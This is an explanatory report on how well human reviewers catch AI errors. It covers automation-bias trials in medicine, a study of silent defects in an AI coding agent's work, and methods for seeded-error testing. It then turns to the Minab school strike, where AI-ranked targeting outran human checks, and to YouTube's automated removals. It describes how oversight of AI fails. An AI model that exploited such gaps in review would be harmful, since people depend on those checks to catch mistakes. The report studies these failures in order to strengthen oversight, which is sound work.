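These figures may not apply in a real clinic. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. A real product also probably wouldn't stay in use if 30 percent of its suggestions were wrong, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that rarer errors would be even easier to miss. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have rated the same 12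 mammograms without suggestions.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a similar but smaller gap. Clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when a decision-support tool suggested the correct diagnosis, and 40 percent of the time when it suggested an incorrect one.

Those studies mostly concern wrong suggestions, but a system that fails to flag a real problem can do as much damage. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, dropped from 71 percent to 39 percent when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also looked at those cases less often and for less time. This suggests that many of them did not examine the evidence properly, rather than examining it and then deferring to the AI.

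Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

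The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The scores are averages over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. Every physician had access to AI, so the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

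In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw estimates of the recommendations' accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. A measured catch rate therefore applies only to the display reviewers used during the test.

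Extra information can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these, about 65 percent.

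The citations seem to have made much of the difference. Physicians who thought that at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 decisions, while those who saw no support kept theirs in 23 of 25. The numbers are small, and a physician who was already inclined to agree with the AI may have read its sources more generously. Still, a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would see it improve by nearly 12 points and miss that its doctors were sometimes giving up correct answers.

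More checking does not always help either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI model was right most of the time but not always, and let them research its answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

### Catching an agent's silent defects

The study by Dissanayake and colleagues is closer to ordinary review work, because participants had to decide whether to accept finished work. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that caused an automatic check to fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case but still passed the check.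 The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The rate rose with programming skill, from 17 percent for beginners to 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An organisation that picks reviewers for their familiarity with AI may therefore be using the wrong criterion, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

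The study also tested several signs that a manager might use in place of a catch rate. Confidence was nearly useless, because participants rated theirs four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect and gave a rating. The amount of typing and mouse movement didn't distinguish success from failure once the researchers allowed for the length of the task. Participants did spend longer on tasks where they resolved the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of that gap may be the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they resolved the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager could reasonably treat very short reviews as a warning, but a long review doesn't prove that the reviewer found anything.

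### Combined performance

A reviewer who misses many errors can still be useful if the errors they catch outweigh the correct outputs they wrongly change. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, examined this question across many experiments. They included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. It would be sensible for an organisation to collect the same three figures about its own review.

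According to a summary by Recchia and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did worse on average, across 106 studies published between 2020 and 2023, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating content. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and usually did better than either alone when the people were better.

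This seriously challenges the assumption that adding a person must make a decision safer. But the studies measured task performance, which can differ from total harm when some errors matter more than others. The average also varied by period, and the analysis found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. All of the studies predate the AI systems now in use. As systems become more accurate than the people who check them, more workplaces may resemble the studies in which people and AI together did worse than the AI alone, but each organisation would have to test that for its own task.

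### What the child-welfare screeners had

The most encouraging evidence comes from a real workplace, a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will be placed in care or reported again. If the predicted risk of going into care was high enough, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

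The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incomplete histories. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. General distrust of the tool would not explain this, because it would have led workers to reject right and wrong scores alike.

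The workers had heard the caller's account, which was not part of the score, and could open the county's records, which held the correct information about a family's history. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, attributes the better decisions to this access and to the workers' freedom to use it. The county also didn't expect them to follow the score every time, since an investigation depends on more than predicted risk.

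Access and freedom can't be the whole explanation, though, because the radiologists in the mammography experiment had the images in front of them and could give any rating they liked. One difference is that a worker can look up a missing family history, whereas recognising a wrong mammogram rating takes judgement. Another is that the mammography system suggested the rating the radiologist had to give. The child-welfare score addressed a narrower question than the one the worker faced, so the worker still had to assess the whole case.

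Most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, so they often barely tested whether workers could catch errors. The researchers observed the workers' decisions after the fact instead of running an experiment, and a rejected score doesn't prove that the final decision was right for the child. A difference in how often workers followed right and wrong scores shows that they could tell them apart to some extent, but it doesn't measure what share of the errors they caught.

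A similar explanation may apply to some other successes. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and a language model together did better than either alone. They found signs that participants had answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If so, the people contributed knowledge that the model lacked, not skill at judging its arguments, and their advantage would shrink as models learned more. But a caller's account or an up-to-date record can remain valuable however good the model is, if the model doesn't have it.

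Two pathology studies from 2026 also report low rates of harm, but both calculate the rate over all assessments, including those where the AI was right. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made the diagnosis worse by adopting a wrong AI prediction in 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, or 0.2 percent. The AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate among them was 10 percent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. Both results are much better than the one in mammography, but they also show why a hospital should look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong.

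### How to run a seeded-error test

An organisation can't assume that its own reviewers resemble the radiologists or the call workers, so it has to test them. Airports test security screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the threat was fictitious. An organisation using AI can test its reviewers in the same way, by placing known mistakes, or seeded errors, in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers correct.

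1. Decide what counts as a catch. The reviewer should have to correct the output before it would have taken effect. If reviewers can only comment or escalate, follow each case to the end, since a comment that nobody acts on prevents no harm.

2. Collect the errors. The best ones are mistakes that the system really made and that audits, appeals or later events brought to light. Two specialists should confirm the right answer to each case independently, so that the test doesn't penalise reviewers who are right.

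3. Include every important type of error that reviewers could catch. In the coding study, the share of silent defects that participants resolved ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. Direction can matter too: De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland, who tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were too high by mistake but were more likely to go along with ones that were too low.

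4. Add outputs that the specialists have confirmed as correct, and count how many of them the reviewers overturn. Without this group the test measures c but not r.

5. Insert the seeds rarely, and make them look like ordinary cases. At one seed per 200 cases, 50 seeds require 10,000 cases, which may take weeks. Inserting them faster makes errors more common than they normally are, and reviewers may then catch more of them than usual.

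6. Prevent the seeds from doing harm. Someone outside the review team should hold the list, and the software should stop any seeded output that a reviewer approves before it reaches a patient or claimant. The seeds must also stay out of official records and future training data.

7. Calculate both rates with their margins of error, and report the catch rate separately for the most harmful errors.

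The test covers only the cases that reviewers open. It can't detect the fraud or the bleed that the system never showed them.

### Seeds that are too easy

An organisation that invents errors to test its reviewers will tend to choose obvious ones. The system's real errors are more likely to occur in hard cases, which people also find hard. Suppose that half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The system is wrong on 1 percent of the easy cases and 19 percent of the hard ones, and reviewers miss 5 percent of errors in easy cases and 35 percent in hard ones. If the organisation spreads its invented errors evenly over both groups, reviewers will miss 20 percent of them and the catch rate will appear to be 80 percent. But 95 percent of the system's own errors are in the hard cases, so reviewers miss about 34 percent of them, and the true catch rate is about 66 percent.

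Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a measure of this gap for software that AI systems write and test. In its simplest form, it is the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors divided by the checker's miss rate on errors that someone else seeded. A ratio of one means the checker fails independently of the system. The ratio in the example above is about 1.7, so the reviewers and the system tend to fail on the same cases. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

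To use this measure, an organisation needs a sample of the system's errors that someone other than the regular reviewers found. A sample of only the errors that reviewers caught would leave out the ones they tend to miss.

### What 40 out of 50 means

Suppose that reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors. The measured catch rate is 80 percent, but another 50 seeds would probably give a slightly different result. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If s is the share caught, n the number of seeds, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its ends are

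(s + z²/2n ± z·√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With s at 0.8 and n at 50, the interval is about 67 to 89 percent. With 160 catches out of 200, it would narrow to between 74 and 85 percent. If ten of the seeds were of the most harmful type and reviewers caught eight, the interval for that type would be 49 to 94 percent, which is too wide to be reassuring. The formula also treats every seed as an independent trial. If two reviewers handled all 50, the result would reflect those two people more than the whole team.

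The weaker benefit system wrongly flags 9,900 genuine claims. If reviewers caught 89 percent of these errors, about 1,100 wrong suspensions would remain, compared with about 3,300 if they caught 67 percent. At €2,000 each, these suspensions would cost between €2.2m and €6.5m.

Catching 40 out of 50 wrong flags easily justifies the investigators' wages, since reviewing the flags saved money at any catch rate above about 5 percent when investigators released no real frauds. Protecting claimants adequately requires a higher rate. If the agency accepts at most 2,000 wrong suspensions per million claims, investigators must catch about 80 percent of the wrong flags. The measured rate just reaches that level, but the lower end of the interval is well below it. The agency would need to see 46 catches out of 50 for the whole interval to lie above 80 percent.

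Review is not an adequate safeguard if the lower end of the interval is below the rate the organisation needs. It is also inadequate if reviewers miss most of the errors that do grave or irreversible harm, even if their average catch rate is good. If the catch rate is not clearly higher than the overturn rate, reviewers may be changing outputs more or less at random. In any of these cases, the organisation can improve the review or limit what the system does without it, but it shouldn't cite the reviewer as the reason the system is safe. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

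### When reviewers know about the test

People who know they are being tested are likely to look harder, so a test can produce a higher catch rate than ordinary work does. The coding study gives some idea of how large the effect might be. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, but participants had also learned that work they had accepted could be wrong.

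The alertness may not last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The groups are small, and different participants faced different tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop is still a good reason to space seeds far apart and to hold back the results of a one-off test until it is over.

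Reviewers may also recognise a seed by an old date or a familiar name, or because a colleague has mentioned the case. The organisation can look for signs of this by comparing the test period with the weeks before it. If reviewers spent longer on each case during the test, or overrode more of the ordinary outputs, the measured catch rate is probably too high.

Telling reviewers that tests happen, without saying when, is fairer than complete secrecy and doesn't have to bias the result. Airport screeners know that some of the weapons they see are fake, but not which ones. If the tests continue permanently, the extra care they encourage becomes part of the normal job, and the measured catch rate reflects how reviewers usually work. A catch rate from a two-week audit that everyone knew about is better read as an upper limit.

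## How speed pressure moves errors to graver actions

A measured catch rate applies only when reviewers have as much time as they had in the test and can still affect what happens next. Speed pressure can change both conditions. Reviewers with less time are likely to miss more errors, which lowers c in the error-cost formula. An organisation in a hurry may also drop the steps between a flag and its most serious consequence, so that each missed error does more harm, which raises L.

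The change is easy to overlook when a system starts with a low-stakes task. If software mistakenly puts a school on a list of buildings to examine, it does little damage. The same mistake can kill people if the list reaches a missile crew before anyone has examined the building.

Speed pressure can move errors to graver actions in three ways. Reviewers get less time for each case, the organisation skips checks between the flag and the action, and the system's ranking determines which options people consider. These problems often occur together but need different remedies. For example, hiring more reviewers gives each of them more time per case but doesn't show them options the system left out.

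### Less time for each case

Suppose a competent review takes 5 minutes and 60 cases arrive each hour. One reviewer can examine 12 cases an hour, so the organisation needs five reviewers. If it employs only one, 48 cases an hour go unexamined, or 384 over an eight-hour day. In practice it would usually need more than five, because cases rarely arrive at a steady rate and reviewers need breaks.

The lone reviewer could instead spend one minute on every case. If a full review catches 80 percent of errors and every case is equally likely to be wrong, fully reviewing 12 of the 60 cases catches 16 percent of all errors. One-minute checks on every case might catch more. But every case would then be logged as approved by a person, whereas 48 unopened cases are at least visible as a gap in the log.

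AI can increase the number of cases much faster than an organisation can hire people to review them. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that the US Defense Department hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Spending five minutes on each would require 84 people working without a pause, and a proper review may take far longer.

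Experiments show that time pressure changes how people use AI advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to solve logic puzzles with different types of AI help. Time pressure made some types more useful than others, and people who tended to rely too much on the AI used it differently from those who didn't. An organisation that tests its reviewers on a quiet day may therefore learn little about how they'll perform on a busy one.

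The research on patent examiners that Naito cites suggests that a shortage of time also harms ordinary work. But neither that research nor the puzzle experiment shows that haste makes the consequences of an error worse. The puzzles end when the participant answers, so a wrong answer can't stop a payment or start an attack. The claim that speed pressure leads to graver actions is based on reasoning about how organisations arrange their work, and on real cases, which are much harder to interpret than experiments.

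### From a flag to an action

Suppose a benefits system wrongly flags 1,000 genuine claimants. Normally a flag prompts a letter asking for documents, which costs each claimant €20 in time and trouble. The replies clear 950 people, and the agency wrongly suspends the payments of the other 50, at a cost of €2,000 each. The total cost is €120,000.

Now suppose a backlog leads the agency to suspend payments before asking for documents. All 1,000 people lose their payments, at a cost of €2m. The system is exactly as accurate as before, so an audit of its accuracy would not reveal that its errors now cost about 17 times as much.

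Human review can also become a formality. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that software at Cigna, a US health insurer, picked out claims in which a test did not match the listed diagnosis, and that the company's doctors then signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process concerned payment for common, low-cost procedures that patients had already received, so it didn't deny anyone care. On Cigna's account, a wrong denial would mean an unexpected bill instead of a missed treatment. But if doctors signed without looking at the files, the software was in effect deciding which claims to deny.

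### Options that nobody considers

A planner who has time to look at only the 20 highest-ranked of 500 possible targets can reject any of those 20, but can't choose a better one from the other 480. War on the Rocks, a defence policy publication, uses the term "triage trap" for this problem, in which AI determines which options a commander sees. It also notes that questioning the AI's reasoning can use up the time the AI saved.

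The legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey argue that such systems leave people in place but increasingly have them confirm outputs instead of examining the intelligence behind them. Designers may regard the slow steps in between as inefficient, but those steps let someone doubt the output and verify it. Woodcock and Dorsey base this argument on how the systems work and do not measure how often it happens.

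A system's label for a case can also keep people from considering an alternative. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls that in 1988 the combat system of the US warship Vincennes displayed an Iranian passenger plane with the symbol for a fighter jet. The crew had data that contradicted the label, but they shot the plane down, killing 290 civilians. Crootof considers automation bias a primary cause. The crew could have questioned the symbol, but only during a confrontation at sea.

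### What is known about the Minab strike

The most important recent case is the destruction of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. Two US Tomahawk missiles hit the school while it was open. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the details come from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

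There are few public findings. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The mission said the failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

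The US government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, then said in July that it might never be possible to say what had happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises other Bloomberg reporting. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the inquiry's report until after the US elections at the earliest.

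Counts of the dead differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, at least 123 of them children. Straight Arrow News cites Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children, and an Iranian state media count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168 as the total number of dead rather than the number of children. Crootof gives at least 175. In all of these accounts, most of the dead were children.

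### A record that nobody corrected

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016, the images show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance to the school. Later images show painted walls and play markings on the ground.

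US records did not keep up. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg report, explains that MIDB, the authoritative US database of targets, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual data entry. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, publicly said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". MIDB's replacement is years behind schedule.

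In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to MIDB, and the remark never reached military commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database, where the school was still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Those later reviews suggest that haste alone does not explain the strike. They took place long before the rush to prepare for war and still left the record wrong. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for MIDB, who alleges that this was normal. In a Sky documentary, he said that the agency's rules required staff to recheck developed targets every three to five years, but that many records went unreviewed for longer. He also said that analysts had fully developed only a small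 fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. If he is right, the agency had too little review capacity for years before the war.

### How the error got through

When the order to attack came, Central Command had little time to make up for those years. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Drone Wars UK, a British group that campaigns against armed drones, quotes Bloomberg's finding that work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts took only days (*Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*). Staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets in that time.

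An earlier effort suggests how long a careful update can take. In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, US intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated targets there, using new satellite images and other intelligence. They needed more than a year to update the critical information.

Several checks that might have caught the error were optional. US doctrine lets a commander order target vetting, in which officials examine new images and any disagreement about what a site is. One former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it remains unclear whether Central Command used the vetting process.

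Another check on targeting had nearly disappeared. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian harm, and their review of targets became routine but never mandatory. ProPublica reports that the Trump administration eliminated about 90 percent of this work and cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, though it later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Former staff members say the teams would have mapped where civilians were and updated the list of schools and hospitals that the military must not strike. Nobody can be sure this would have saved the school, and the officials who described the inquiry didn't claim it would have.

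According to Straight Arrow News, CNN reported in July that the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes despite the warnings. Two of them said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

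CNN's account is hard to reconcile fully with Bloomberg's. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high at each stage of review. If so, the reviewers had no particular reason to doubt the record, whereas CNN's sources describe commanders who were warned about it and went ahead anyway. Both could be true if the warnings reached commanders but not the staff below them, or if a warning about an old record looked like a routine formality. Better information would help reviewers who never receive a warning, but stopping commanders from overriding one requires a rule that halts the strike until someone has resolved it.

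Minab was a failure with humans in the loop, as that term is usually defined. People reportedly approved targets throughout. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all took part in the process, and Pentagon officials say that humans decide whether to strike.

### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, was central to the planning. It combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images and intercepted communications, and helps staff choose targets and weapons. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven has included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, since late 2024, and that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets ranked by strategic importance.

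Reports describe the AI's contribution differently. The Decoder writes that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that the Minab compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. Both accounts can be true, because a system can rank sites from an old list without having discovered them.

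Bloomberg's later account supports this reading. The Minab site went into Maven with its wrong classification, along with many other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Staff had spent hours preparing such lists in past conflicts, but much of the work now took minutes. No available report shows that an AI system independently chose to attack a school.

Officials involved in the inquiry also said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven. These staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality.

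Palantir's reply may be correct, but if the staff thought the software was checking the records and the company thought the government was, nobody was checking them. An organisation that uses such a system should find out which errors its reviewers believe the software catches, and test whether it catches them.

### Human error or overreliance on AI

Officials first explained the mistake as "human error in wartime". They said new technology was unlikely to have caused it, according to a New York Times report of 11 March cited by Klare. Albergotti's sources agreed, blaming the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists, and Albergotti argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake. A closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, which had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

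Crootof also thinks blaming AI would be a mistake, but she blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets. She points to earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, in 2015 and 2021, that killed civilians by mistake. In her view, the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, but lacks the institutional commitment to do so.

The explanation that people relied too heavily on AI came mainly from the officials who described the inquiry in September, six months after Albergotti's article. Bad data explains why the record was wrong, while overreliance may explain why people who handled the record just before the strike didn't question it. Woodcock and Dorsey combine the two explanations, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but carried it into operations quickly and on a large scale, with fewer opportunities to verify it.

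The evidence for the data failure is much stronger than the evidence for overreliance on Maven. Satellite images and public listings confirm that the site was a school. The evidence for overreliance consists of anonymous descriptions of an unpublished report, with no indication of how many people relied on Maven or whether they would have checked the record without it. The effect of time pressure is also uncertain. The inquiry's officials considered it important, but the mistake had gone uncorrected through years of slower work, so a few more days might have made no difference unless someone had used them to look at new images.

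Since the strike, Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office have made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg Maven had already caught some anomalies. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing targets before a strike. But Maven still can't correct the authoritative database, so a person has to act on what it flags.

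### Eighty-six seconds and twenty seconds

War on the Rocks states that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave "roughly eighty-six seconds per targeting decision". The figure comes from dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by 1,000, not from timing reviewers.

The 86-second figure would be the time available for each decision only if one person had approved every target in turn on the day of the attack. Staff assessed the targets over several days before it, and many people worked at once. In a hypothetical case, ten teams each working 12 hours a day for four days would have had about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The real figure could be higher or lower. A single commander who had to approve the whole list in an afternoon would have had less than 86 seconds for each target, even if the teams below had taken much longer.

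In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, an Israeli military system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine's sources were Israeli intelligence officers who had taken part in the war. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who it said must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The military was describing what its rules require and the officers what they did, so the two statements don't settle whether the rules were followed. If the officers' account is accurate, the check had almost no chance of finding the most important kind of error, because confirming that a target is a man doesn't show that he is a militant,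 however long the check takes.

The 20-second figure comes from people who say they did the reviews, though they were anonymous and may not have been typical. The 86-second figure shows only how fast the strikes came. A manager assessing a civilian system should be just as careful with an average calculated by dividing the working day by the number of cases, and should ask for the times of individual reviews.

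### The military case for speed

Armed forces want speed because slow decisions can also lead to deaths. A document released by the Australian Department of Defence (2024) explains the argument for speed through the "OODA loop", a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A force that completes the cycle faster than its enemy can outmanoeuvre it, and AI helps by interpreting more data than people could. The document also raises the question of where this leaves room for ethical deliberation.

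Cooper made a similar case in March, saying that AI helps leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Planners of the Iran campaign wanted to paralyse the country's forces before they could respond, and Klare reports that US officials saw an advantage in choosing new targets quickly enough to stop those forces from recovering. By the White House's count, the US struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

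ProPublica reports that critics of the civilian-harm teams thought that the laws of war and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could discourage commanders from adapting quickly. They are right that extra review carries risk. A commander who waits for a second opinion may lose a target that is about to attack, and soldiers may die as a result.

The argument is most convincing when the threat determines how quickly someone must respond. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes automatic air defences that respond to incoming missiles faster than a human operator could. Such systems have been in use for decades. A person who had to approve each shot might do so too late. An incoming missile in a defined area is also fairly easy to distinguish from other objects, although air defence can still go badly wrong, as it did with the Vincennes.

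The school in Minab was a very different target, a fixed building that wasn't about to attack anyone. The deadline came from the plan to hit a thousand targets at once. Surprise can be a real military advantage, but it depends more on the speed of the attack than on the speed of the checks. Much of the checking could have been done years earlier if the responsible agencies had kept their records up to date.

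Even a late check might have been feasible. Suppose an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each target with recent images and public maps. Checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 people. Analysts would need more time for ambiguous sites, and they would have to know the language and have the right images. Still, the estimate suggests that a brief check for one common kind of error can fit into a schedule too tight for a full review of every target.

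War on the Rocks agrees that militaries must at least match their adversaries' capabilities, and that they can't keep their current form of oversight while using AI at full speed. But it argues that they should redesign oversight instead of abandoning it, because restraint helps hold alliances together and maintain public support. Crootof adds a more practical reason, citing a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. A missile that hits the wrong building can't be used against the right one, so fewer mistakes can make a force more effective.

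### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

The UK is building its own network, the Digital Targeting Web, to shorten the time between identifying a target and attacking it. Drone Wars UK describes it as a way to link "sensors" (the systems that find a target), "deciders" (the commanders who choose what to do) and "effectors" (the weapons that carry out the decision). AI would support the commanders.

The British government says that people will remain responsible. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* summarises an answer to Parliament in which the defence minister Luke Pollard said that autonomous weapons can reduce the risk to personnel and help forces operate where an enemy blocks access. He also said that humans must be involved when Britain uses weapons that detect, select and engage targets, and that their involvement should be appropriate to the context.

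Critics doubt that this policy limits much. Computer Weekly reports that Drone Wars UK considers the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The group's director, Chris Cole, accepts that computers process data faster than people, but argues that faster targeting erodes human oversight and will inevitably kill more civilians. That prediction is too confident, since commanders could choose to spend the time saved by faster processing on checks.

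The policy's promise of human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets doesn't necessarily cover software that only recommends targets, as Maven does and much of the Digital Targeting Web may do. Even if it did, the people who reportedly approved the Minab strike would probably have met the requirement. A stronger policy would state how much time reviewers must have, which records they must check, and what happens to a target nobody has checked.

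## What happened when organisations removed reviewers

People approved the targets at Minab, however quickly they did it. In the four examples below, organisations let a system's output take effect on a large scale without anyone first examining each case. YouTube did this with video removals in 2020, Michigan with accusations of unemployment fraud, and Australia with welfare debts, and all three made a great many mistakes. The fourth, a test for diabetic eye disease, has worked well enough that clinics still use it.

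### YouTube's removals in 2020

YouTube uses machine learning to find videos that may break its rules, and normally sends them to human reviewers. It had about 10,000 reviewers. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), they clear millions of machine-flagged videos every quarter. The software therefore wrongly flagged many videos, but these errors did little harm while a person checked each video before YouTube removed it.

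When the pandemic kept most reviewers at home, YouTube let its software remove videos by itself and widened the range of videos the software would remove. The alternative was to limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled.

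The table compares the first quarter of 2020, which was mostly before the change, with the second, the first full quarter after it. The removal figures are from Tubefilter (2020), the appeal figures from MyJoyOnline and the success rates from YouTube. The other figures are calculated from these.

| | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
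| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Users appealed against nearly the same share of removals as before, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed. This suggests that removals had become less accurate. However, YouTube changed how it counted appeals in June 2020, so the two quarters may not be strictly comparable.

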